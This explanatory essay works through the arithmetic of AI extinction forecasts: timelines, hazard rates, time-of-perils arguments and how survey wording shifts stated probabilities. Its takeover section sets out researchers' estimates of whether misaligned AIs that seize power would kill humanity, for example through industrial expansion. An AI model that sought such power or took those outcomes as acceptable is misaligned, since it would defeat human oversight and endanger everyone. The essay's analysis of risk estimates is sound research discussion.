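Anyone with a timeline near the bottom of the table would have to be almost certain that AGI would kill everyone, and quickly, to agree with him. Someone who thinks AGI has less than a 10% chance of arriving in time could agree only if they thought weaker AI could kill everyone.

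The calculation can also start from the probability of extinction and give a minimum probability that AGI arrives by a certain date. If Nora gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance, and thinks AGI would have a 30% chance of causing extinction, she must give AGI by 2036 at least a 33% chance. This again assumes that the danger is the same for every arrival date.

### The shape of the timeline

Nora's answer for 2036 remained a range because she said nothing about the years after 2033. An analyst who wants a single number could fit a curve to the credences she gave, but the choice of curve can greatly change the answer.

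The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, is a good example because its members publish their uncertainty as well as their medians. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His last date is later than the model's 2062, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. An Automated Coder is not AGI, but if Nora adopted the same three dates for AGI, her credence in AGI by the end of 2036 would have to be between 50% and 90%.

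| How the analyst fills in the curve | AGI by end of 2036 | Extinction by then, at 30% and no delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve through the 10% and 50% dates | 88% | 26% |
| Log-normal curve, which tails off slowly, through the 50% and 90% dates | 62% | 19% |
| Even spread between the 50% and 90% dates | 53% | 16% |

The bell curve ignores Lifland's 90% date and reaches 90% in 2037, almost fifty years earlier. Saying "probably around 2032, and I'd be surprised if it were before mid-2027" can lead listeners to make the same mistake, because they tend to assume that the uncertainty is about the same on both sides of 2032.

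The group's forecasts for superintelligence were wider still. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Lifland's corresponding dates were 2028 and 2165. A symmetrical curve would badly misrepresent Kokotajlo's forecast because it would put his median for superintelligence at 2111, while his median for AI that matches the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work was December 2030, according to the AI Futures Project. His range alone is consistent with any probability from 10% to 90% for superintelligence by 2036. If superintelligence had a 30% chance of causing extinction, and did so without delay, the probability of extinction by 2036 would be anywhere from 3% to 27%.

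Those very late dates are also for superintelligence specifically. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave only a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that dates across the field depend heavily on the milestone being forecast. In one survey of AI researchers, the median dates for two definitions of full automation were 69 years apart. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the difference between AI being able to do a job and employers using it for that job. The delay in the formula has to start from the milestone that the timeline forecasts. For example, extinction three years after companies have handed most work to AI could be fifteen years after AI was first able to do the work.

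The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved both men's medians for expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier than in January, to around mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland. If someone with Lifland's timeline gave a 30% chance that the arrival of such AI would immediately cause extinction, the date by which they gave a 15% chance of extinction would move from January 2035 to mid-2033. Their probability that AI ever kills everyone need not change. An earlier median raises that probability only if the person has also become surer that AGI will come, or thinks that an earlier AGI would be more dangerous.

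In its later update, the AI Futures Project made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as technically feasible. On that condition, Brendan Halstead, who joined the other two forecasters, gave an Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. A reader has to adjust the 80% for the chance of a slowdown before using it to estimate what will actually happen. Someone who shares Halstead's view of the technology, but sees a 25% chance that governments or companies will slow it down enough to prevent an Automated Coder by 2035, should use 60% (75% of 80%). If that person also thinks AI is less dangerous after a slowdown, they need separate estimates of the danger with and without one.

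### If early AGI is more dangerous

So far Nora's 30% has applied to every arrival date. Many people who worry about AI would reject this, because they think a few more years would help researchers make AGI safe. Alexander writes that longer timelines make successful safety work more likely. He also thinks p(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower with a very good safety team that has years to work than with a mediocre team rushed by its company.

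The AI Futures Project's model suggests another reason. In its simulations, fast progress before the full automation of coding tends to go with fast progress afterwards. AI research then speeds up more sharply than the group assumed for *AI 2027* in 35% of the runs that produce a superhuman coder in 2027, compared with 17% of all runs. Such a takeoff would leave people less time to notice and correct mistakes. Kokotajlo isn't sure the pattern is right. He suspects that if AGI comes late, the final stage could be extremely fast because huge amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then.

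The next table shows three views Nora could hold about danger. For simplicity, she is now certain that AGI will arrive eventually, and her overall credence in extinction given AGI is 30% under each view.

| | Chance of arrival | Danger constant | Early AGI worse | Late AGI worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives 2027 to 2030 | 25% | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| AGI arrives 2031 to 2033 | 25% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
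| AGI arrives after 2033 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Extinction by end of 2033, no delay | | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| Extinction by end of 2036, no delay | | 15 to 30% | 20 to 30% | 10 to 30% |

If early AGI is worse, the risk is concentrated in the next few years. With a three-year delay, her credence in extinction by the end of 2033 would rise from 7.5% to 12.5%, even with no change in her timeline or her overall view of the danger.

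She could also hold a more extreme view, giving extinction a 60% probability if AGI comes by the end of 2033 and zero if it comes later, or the reverse. Her average would still be 30%, but her probability of extinction by the end of 2033 would be 30% in the first case and zero in the second. So even if extinction would follow AGI without delay, the 15% figure assumes that the risk is the same whether AGI comes before or after the end of 2033.

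Alexander faced this kind of dependence when he considered a pause in AI development. His p(doom) was 20% before he thought a pause was realistic. He now puts the chance that the US and China agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return at about 40%. Multiplying 20% by the 60% chance of no pause gives 12%, but he doesn't adopt that number because he thinks pauses are more likely in worlds that were already safer. He also expects a pause mostly to postpone the danger, perhaps for centuries, and postponement doesn't lower a p(doom) that has no deadline.

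A pause would lower the probability of extinction by a given date. Alexander thinks a good pause could delay advanced AI by 20 to 50 years. Someone who agreed with him on everything but was forecasting extinction by 2050 would have a strong reason to give a lower probability than his undated one.

### From takeover to extinction

Some forecasters instead estimate the chance of an AI takeover, then the chance of extinction if one happens. In a 2026 online discussion, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, his colleague Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of literal human extinction at about 25% if misaligned AIs take over. Multiplying the two gives about 9%.

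The 9% covers takeovers by about 2036 and extinctions as late as the 2330s, because Greenblatt counts extinction if it happens within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He has explained that he was imagining most of the deaths within a few years, but that full extinction might take considerably longer. Most of the 9% may therefore fall after the decade. Based on the two numbers alone, the chance of extinction by takeover within the decade could be anywhere from 0 to 9%. If the takeovers were spread evenly over the ten years and extinction always took five years, only takeovers in the first half would count, which gives 4.4%. If extinction always took fifteen years, the chance would be zero.

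The two numbers also come from different people. Shlegeris said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow a takeover, so combining the numbers gives a fair guess at Shlegeris's view. But his own estimate might differ from Greenblatt's, and if it were 15% instead of 25%, the product would be about 5%. He could also think that takeovers in the next ten years would be deadlier, or less deadly, than those Greenblatt had in mind.

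Greenblatt's 25% is itself made up of other estimates. He thinks that if AIs held all the power and had no reason to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion that might boil the oceans. But even a very slight motive to spare people could be enough, because doing so would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually control. He gives about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive, either because they care a little about humans themselves or because others would trade with them for human survival. He gives about a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough, perhaps because the AIs are impatient or competing with one another.

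After some adjustments, he puts the probability of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. He adds 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people, and 5% for extinction during the takeover itself in cases where the expansion wouldn't cause it. The parts come to about 23%, close to his rounded figure.

The result depends heavily on the 85% estimate. A commenter on the post accepted the outline of the argument but put the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. Extinction after a takeover would then be at least about 85% likely, by Greenblatt's reasoning about AIs that don't care. Multiplying that by Shlegeris's 35% gives a total of about 30% instead of 9%, with no change in the timeline.

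Greenblatt counts as dead anyone whom AIs have changed into an extremely different person without consent, for example by rewiring their brain. Some of his extinction cases could therefore include living human bodies, so his credence in the death of every human in the ordinary sense may be a little below 25%. He also expects about half of the people now alive to die after a takeover, averaged over the possible outcomes. Combined with Shlegeris's 35%, this gives a typical person about a 17.5% chance of dying because of a takeover in the next ten years, twice the figure for extinction.

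### Published decompositions of p(doom)

Grey and Segerie observe that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). People who show their working usually multiply a chain of conditional probabilities, but their chains include different steps and end with different events.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used one of the best-known chains of premises to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He describes estimates built on his premises as lower bounds, since such a catastrophe could happen without every premise being true. His estimate has an end date, which makes it more useful than most for comparison with a timeline. But an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone, so even as a lower bound, his 10% is compatible with a much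 lower probability of extinction by 2070. Small errors at each step can also make a long chain misleading. Carlsmith discusses that objection, but notes that forecasting the conclusion directly can hide how many things have to go wrong.

Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he gives a 30% chance that humanity's potential will be permanently curtailed in some other way, such as by a dictatorship or a nuclear war. This adds 80% × 30%, or 24 points, so his probability of an existential catastrophe once AI has passed that point is about 44%. His stated p(doom) of 20% matches only the first figure, but the other 24 points also include some extinction risk, since he counts a bioweapon that kills everyone.

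*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) uses eleven reasons to reject AI doom compiled by the podcaster Liron Shapira, such as "AGI isn't coming soon" and "Unaligned ASI will spare us". It estimates how likely each one is to be wrong and multiplies the results to get 42.22%. The multiplication is correct only if each probability is estimated assuming that the earlier claims are wrong. For example, someone who thinks misaligned AI would be hard to stop in general may think it harder still once it has gone far beyond human intelligence.

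The author then averages the 42.22% with the median forecast of superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Their median was a 0.88% chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. With a 60% weight on their figure, the average is 17.42%. The two numbers describe different events, but this has little effect on the result, because replacing 0.88% with zero would lower it by only about half a percentage point.

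The weight has a much larger effect, and the author calls it largely arbitrary. A year earlier, the author's chain gave about 37.5%, which a different method of accounting for other people's views reduced to 3.38%. The final figure has since risen fivefold, mostly because the method changed. If the author had again given superforecasters an 80% weight, the average would have been about 9%.

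## Converting a probability from one period to another

Forecasts of extinction cover different periods. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" was for a decade, while other people answer for the century or give no end date. Each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived until then, so converting between periods by simple proportion, as many people do, works tolerably well only over short periods. This method turns 10% in ten years into 1% a year, 74% over the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100, 100% over a hundred years, and more than 100% over anything longer.

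### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the probability per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is constant, a simple formula gives the chance of surviving any number of years. With h for the rate and T for the number of years, the probability of survival is e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718. The probability p of extinction within those years is whatever remains:

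p = 1 − e^(−hT)

Solving this for the rate gives:

h = −ln(1 − p) / T

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a 10% chance of extinction in a decade, 1 − p is 0.9 and −ln(0.9) is about 0.105. Dividing by ten years gives a rate of 1.05% a year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of surviving the 74 years to the end of 2100 would be 46%, and the chance of extinction would be 54%.

The same method works for a median. Suppose someone says we have five years left and means that there is a 50% chance of extinction within five years. At a constant rate, the chance of survival halves every five years, so the chance of extinction is 75% within ten years and about 94% within twenty. It is about 13% in the first year alone, which many people who talk about having five years left might not accept.

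Short periods can mislead in the other direction, because a small monthly risk adds up quickly. The AI Futures Project has proposed limiting the existential risk that each leading AI company creates, for example to 1% a month. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates that a hazard rate of 0.01 a month amounts to about 11% over a year. The limit would apply to each company separately, so if five companies each ran a 1% monthly risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 45%.

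### The Stern Review

The *Stern Review*, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, shows what a constant rate implies over long periods. It found no ethical reason to give benefits less weight merely because the people receiving them would live later, but it did allow for the possibility that nobody would be alive to benefit, which it put at 0.1% a year.

That rate gives about a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century. Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, finds this figure plausible, if depressing, but finds the same rate's implications for later dates implausible. Humanity would have a 99.3% chance of going extinct within 5,000 years, and less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years, which is about how long people have already been farming.

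The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, whom Rendall cites, thought the 0.1% was at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, the chance of extinction within a century is 1%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 37%.

If each of the two rates has a 50% chance of being the true one, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is the average of 37% and almost nothing, or about 18%. Using the average rate of 0.055% instead gives only 0.4%. The average rate understates the chance of survival over long periods because nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that the rate is low.

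The same applies to AI over much shorter periods. Suppose a speaker thinks there is an 80% chance that advanced AI is harmless and a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it has a 50% chance per decade of killing everyone. Her credence in extinction within ten years is 10%. Compounding that 10% every decade would give 54% by 2100, but her credence by then is only about 20%, because it can't exceed the 20% chance that AI is dangerous.

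### Why a constant rate is an added assumption

Someone with a credence of 10% in extinction by the end of 2036 can consistently hold any credence from 10% to 100% in extinction by 2100, since the probability cannot fall as the period gets longer. The 54% figure follows only if they also believe that the danger will be the same every year, and few people who worry about AI believe that.

Many of them expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence. If it arrives and people survive the first few years, they think, the worst is probably over. Someone with this view could give 10% to extinction by 2036 and 12% by 2100. To find the rate between two horizons, we divide the two chances of survival:

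h = ln[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂)] / (T₂ − T₁)

If the probability of extinction is 10% by 2036 and 12% by 2100, the rate after 2036 is about 0.035% a year. The two probabilities are consistent, even though that is a thirtieth of the average rate before 2036. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, made a similar calculation from experts' forecasts of engineered pandemics and found an implied yearly rate that rose until 2050 and then fell.

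The following table shows four patterns that all give a 10% chance of extinction by the end of 2036.

| Yearly hazard rate | By end of 2029 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2050 | By end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 1.05% | 3% | 10% | 22% | 54% |
| Falling: starts at 1.46% and halves every ten years | 4% | 10% | 16% | 19% |
| Early peak: 3.4% from 2032 to 2034, otherwise 0.035% | 0.1% | 10% | 10.4% | 12% |
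| Late peak: 1.05% to 2036, 10% from 2037 to 2046, then 0.035% | 3% | 10% | 67% | 68% |

Someone who thinks superintelligence will probably arrive around 2040 might expect the late peak. She and someone who expects an early peak would give the same probability of extinction in the next decade, but her probability of extinction by 2100 is more than five times as high. The patterns also differ before 2036. Someone who expects nothing very dangerous until 2032 can give 10% to the decade but only 0.1% to the years up to 2029. A constant rate would imply 3% for those years.

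A constant rate, however low, makes extinction certain eventually, so it also conflicts with any p(doom) below 100% that has no end date. If Nora gives a 24% chance to AGI ever killing everyone, she can assume a rate of 1.05% a year for at most 26 years. By then the cumulative probability has reached 24%, and the rate must drop to zero.

Long-term survival may be impossible even if the rate falls. When the rate changes over time, the exponent in the survival formula is the area under a graph of the rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, call this area the cumulative risk, and long-term survival is possible only if it is finite. If the rate is 1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the area grows without limit and extinction is eventually certain, though it could take an extremely long time. If the rate instead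 falls to a quarter of its first-year level in the second year, a ninth in the third and so on, the total risk over all time is less than 2%.

### Dangers that depend on progress rather than time

A state risk accumulates for as long as people are exposed to it. Nuclear weapons are an example, because somebody might use them in any year that they exist. A transition risk comes from making a change, such as building the first superintelligence, and may disappear once people have made the change safely.

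A yearly rate describes a state risk fairly well, but the yearly rate for a transition risk depends on how fast the transition happens. Suppose that developing superintelligence carries a 10% chance of killing everyone, however long it takes. Spreading the work over twenty years instead of ten would roughly halve the yearly rate and leave the total at 10%. Gan points out that a slowdown therefore leaves the transition risk unchanged while adding to the state risk, because less capable but still dangerous models stay in use for longer. The slowdown helps only if people use the extra time to make the models safer.

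Gan cites a worked example from the AI Futures Project in which humanity has a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI during an 18-month burst of progress. That is an average hazard rate of about 7.7% a month. If the same rate continued for another 18 months, the chance would reach 94%. But if all the danger came from developing stronger models, and development then stopped, the chance would stay at 75%.

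### The time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis holds that the danger is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought technological civilizations might typically go through a period in which they can destroy themselves before they learn to control what they have invented. Someone who gives a 10% probability of extinction by 2036 and 12% by 2100 is describing a very short time of perils.

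The longer the speaker expects humanity to last, the further the risk must fall. At a constant 10% per decade, or about 1.05% a year, humanity's chance of surviving a thousand years is about one in 38,000. For an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, the average risk would have to be about 0.007% a year, roughly 150 times lower.

The philosopher David Thorstad has examined the hypothesis because of its role in an argument about value. Many people who think the risk of extinction is high also think that reducing it would be astronomically valuable, since so many people could live in the future. *High risk, low reward* argues that these beliefs are in tension. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries on average, so preventing extinction in this century doesn't save a vast future. At 0.1% per century, the average is nearly a thousand centuries.

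A time of perils would resolve the conflict only if it were short and the risk afterwards were very low. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, and measures that value in centuries of human life like the present one.

| Risk per century after the perils end | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
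| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

In the right-hand column the later risk makes almost no difference, because humanity would have about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty centuries with a 20% risk in each. Thorstad compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying every day. It makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

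Someone forecasting extinction by 2100 can rely on a much weaker version of the hypothesis. The 10% and 12% forecast only requires the rate to be low from 2036 to 2100. The rate could rise again in 2101 without affecting either number, though they should still have some reason to expect the rate to fall by 2036.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, called the hypothesis "probably false". In *High risk, low reward* he concludes more cautiously that the arguments for it are inconclusive. People usually think the risk is high because new technology has given humanity the means to destroy itself. Thorstad's general objection is that later technology will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain why.

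One proposed explanation is that humanity will become wiser. Sagan hoped for this, and so does the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks humanity as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains in much detail why this should happen or how it would reduce the risk enough. He takes unity as an example. The leaders of a united humanity would care about everyone's survival, while a single country's leaders care mainly about their own people. But for a country with 5% of the world's population, uniting with the rest would make survival at most twenty times as important to those in charge. For India or China, which each have more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold, and the hypothesis needs a much larger change than either.

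Another possibility is settling other planets, which would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at about one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six from all causes. Thorstad doubts that colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligent machine that had taken control of Earth. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but they are thousands of years away.

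Thorstad rates an argument from economics more highly. As people grow richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose if everyone dies, so they should be willing to spend more on safety. The risk could then rise with economic growth at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's early version of this argument, the risk came from consumption. Thorstad objected that the main dangers, AI and bioterrorism, come from technology, and that safety research can create dangers too. For example, technology that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. He also objected that the model assumed societies would spend the best possible amount on safety, when real countries have an incentive to leave the cost to others.

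Trammell and Aschenbrenner built a new model in which advancing technology directly raises the hazard rate, and they think it withstands Thorstad's criticism. In the model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Even if the planner cares little about the distant future, growing wealth can lower the hazard rate fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. This requires extra consumption to lose value quickly enough as people get richer, and giving up consumption to reduce the hazard rate by enough.

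The model addresses Thorstad's complaint about consumption, but much less of his complaint about how countries behave. Its single planner acts for the whole world and so can't leave the burden to rivals, as governments and AI companies can. The fall in risk it describes may also be too slow for the AI forecasts in this debate. Someone who expects the danger to peak in 2033 can't rely on decades of rising wealth to reduce it by 2036.

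The argument that matters most for those forecasts is that AI itself could end the time of perils. Thorstad left it out, saying it raised too many questions to settle in the same paper, but Rendall makes it in his reply. He treats superintelligence mainly as a transition risk, so much of the danger may be over if humanity survives its arrival. Superintelligence may also prove impossible to build, in which case that danger never existed. And a benign superintelligence that gained a permanent advantage over all its rivals might also protect people from the other risks.

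Rendall concedes that some risk might continue after the transition unless one benign system achieved such an advantage. Otherwise, each new, more powerful system could bring another transition with its own chance of disaster, and a series of such transitions would look much like a constant rate of risk. He puts the probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 to 10%. When a reader asked why he hadn't said 0.5% or 50%, he answered that the estimate was his subjective judgement and that he was fairly confident 0.5% was too low.

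A 5% chance of lasting safety, though a rough figure, makes survival for 10,000 years about a thousand times more likely than it would be at the *Stern Review*'s constant rate. But it does little to support a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and 12% by 2100. Anyone who makes that forecast has to think that if humanity survives to 2036, it is almost 98% likely to survive the following 64 years.

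## How the wording of a question changes the probability given

People rarely have a probability of extinction ready, so the number they give depends partly on how they are asked. Elicitation is the procedure for getting a probability from a person. It includes the wording of the event, the form of the answer, any examples or instructions, and any reward for accuracy.

Even experts can find it awkward to give probabilities on a subject they know well. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) reports on a project that tried several methods with experts on cancer of the oesophagus. When the experts marked their answers on a line from 0 to 1, they felt the line gave them very little to go by, and they seemed to space their marks to look neat. They also tried imagining a hundred patients and saying how many would show some characteristic. In a third method, an expert compared a bet on the event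 with a lottery whose odds she knew. Her probability for the event was the chance of winning the lottery at which she found the two equally attractive. The experts often found these lotteries hard to imagine, and the method was too slow for the thousands of probabilities the project needed.

These methods work even less well for extinction. We can observe only one humanity, and a prize that pays out only if everyone dies is worthless because nobody would be left to collect it. Most people who ask about extinction ask for a percentage.

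### A percentage or "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risks in 2022 for experts and superforecasters. For comparison, it asked 912 college graduates to give their probabilities as percentages. Their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The institute went back to the same group with a different question. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X chance".

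| Median answer | Percentage, no examples | "1 in X", with examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Taken literally, the new answers imply that human extinction this century is less likely than a given baby becoming president. Arguments changed the estimates much less. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, reports that the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3% over the whole tournament.

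The two answers also imply different views of how dangerous AGI is. If someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, thinks only AGI could kill everyone, and gives extinction from AI by then a 2% chance, she must think AGI has at least a 4% chance of killing everyone if it arrives. If she instead gives extinction a 1 in 30 million chance, that minimum falls to 1 in 15 million, and she could reasonably ignore the danger.

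The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. To separate them, a researcher would have to show some people the examples and ask for a percentage, and ask others for "1 in X" without examples. The graduates were also answering for a second time, and some may have taken the new question as a hint that their first answers were too high.

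Some evidence suggests that the examples alone can affect the answers. In follow-up work, the institute kept the reference list but removed the least likely events, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger told Rodriguez that these people might be bad at judging small probabilities, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they just meant that the risk is very low, their number depends on where the list stops.

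The format of the probability could matter too. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies, such as 3 in 10,000, for probabilities below 1%, because percentages that small need decimals. A person who thinks in whole percentages can't express a risk between 0% and 1%. But in the "1 in X" format, X gets bigger as the risk gets smaller, so people comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the second risk is larger.

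Examples can also raise an estimate. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Karger also recalled a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%. Some people apparently use a percentage in the teens to mean "unlikely".

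When the institute asked the college graduates in what year humanity would go extinct, the median answer was 2500, which fits badly with the tiny probabilities. Suppose one person gave all the median answers, and that by 2500 they meant a 50% chance of extinction by that year. If they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5%, the average yearly risk would have to be about two and a half times as high after 2100 as before. If they put it at 1 in 15 million, the yearly risk would have to be about two million times as high. The comparison is rough, because the median respondent to one question may not be the median respondent to another, but it gives a reason not to treat the smaller number as the group's real belief.

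As of September 2024, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected a weaker effect on them, because most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are more fluent in probability. That seems likely, but the effect was so large that even a much weaker one would matter. If the new format reduced the experts' 3% by a factor of only a thousand, the result would be about 1 in 33,000.

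Karger proposed testing the methods on rare events whose frequencies are known, such as deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators. A team led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov had begun such an experiment. In early results from a few hundred people, some ways of asking gave more accurate answers than others.

### Whether researchers' 5% means something tiny

The experiment raises a doubt about the 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. They too might have answered one in several million if asked differently. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, thinks this is unlikely to be a big problem. In her *FAQ* on its methods, she points out that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001%, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally write 0% or 1%. She accepts that many of the zeros and ones probably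 stand for tiny fractions, but changing them would not affect the median.

This answers the worry about rounding, but not the possibility that people use 5% to mean just "a small chance", as Khan seems to have used 15%. Grace's argument from the other answers is stronger. Many researchers gave 10%, 50% or more. If 5% means less than 1%, it is unclear what 10% means, or how far to reduce the higher answers. It would also be odd for many researchers to hold real credences above 10% while hardly any held one near 5%.

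She adds that if a few examples of rare events were enough to correct people's estimates, those who had thought hard about the subject should already have come across such examples and corrected theirs. Yet researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those the rest gave. This is decent evidence for her point, though people who already find the danger plausible may be more inclined to think about it.

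Grace also notes that, as far as she knows, only one experiment has found the effect. Even if others confirm it, she adds, the answers given after seeing the examples may not be the more reliable ones. Her arguments make it hard to believe that the researchers' median is really one in millions. They are easier to reconcile with a true median of, say, 2% among people who wrote 5%.

The wording of the event had a smaller effect on researchers' answers. Grace's team randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. The median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances", but 10% when the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the narrower event should not get the higher probability. Different people answered the two versions, so no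 individual contradicted themselves. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the danger easier to imagine.

### When "50%" means "no idea"

In ordinary speech, "fifty-fifty" often means that the speaker doesn't know. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) looked at surveys in which surprisingly many people had answered 50 when asked about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. In two studies, they found that the excess of 50s came from open-ended questions, where people could write in any number, and disappeared when people chose from a scale with the options printed on it.

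A few such answers can distort the mean. Suppose 90 people out of 100 give extinction a 1% chance and the other ten write 50% because they have no idea. The mean is then 5.9%, though nobody believes the chance is close to that. The median is still 1%, which is one reason to prefer medians in surveys about extinction.

*What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) examined how to redistribute excess answers of 50% to other values. A simpler remedy is to ask people what they meant. In *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012), 1,020 people judged their own chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then said whether their answer was a good estimate or meant that they did not know.

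Removing every answer of 50% would discard some real opinions and keep some guesses at other numbers. *What can we learn from the fifties?* tested whether answers were informative, using American survey data from 1999 to 2001 about returns on shares. At least 65% of the 50s were uninformative, so up to 35% may have reflected real opinions. The 50s made up at most 70% of the uninformative answers the test identified, so people also express ignorance with other numbers.

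When a forecaster says there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, she may have worked out that 2035 is her median date, or she may mean that she doesn't know. Asking for her probabilities of AGI by 2030 and by 2060 would help distinguish the two. If she answers 50% for those years as well, she is either describing a very strange timeline or expressing ignorance. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, tried to prevent this confusion by telling respondents that 50% means an event is "equally likely as unlikely" to occur. Someone with no idea might still answer 50% under that definition.

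### Asking for a year or for a probability

A researcher can ask about a timeline by fixing the number of years ("How likely is AGI to arrive within 20 years?") or by fixing the probability ("Within how many years is AGI 50% likely to arrive?"). In the second form, a respondent can't use 50% to mean "no idea", because the question supplies that number. In principle, the two forms should get consistent answers, so someone who thinks AGI is 50% likely within 20 years should answer "50%" to the first and "20 years" to the second.

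Survey respondents give very different AI timelines depending on whether the question fixes the year or the probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 survey that randomly split respondents between the two wordings. Half gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the other half estimated when the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group given fixed probabilities expected a 50% chance of it within 17 years, or by about 2040, while the group given fixed years put the same point 34 years away, in about 2057.

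The same kind of gap had appeared in the earlier surveys. Grace and her co-authors don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. This produces the published date of 2047, which need not match what any respondent believed.

Suppose an analyst thinks such machines would have a 30% chance of causing extinction, and would do so at once or not at all. The probability of extinction then reaches 15% in about 2040 on the first group's timeline and in about 2057 on the second group's. The probability of extinction by 2050 is therefore above 15% on the first timeline and below 15% on the second, only because the survey asked the two groups for dates in different ways.

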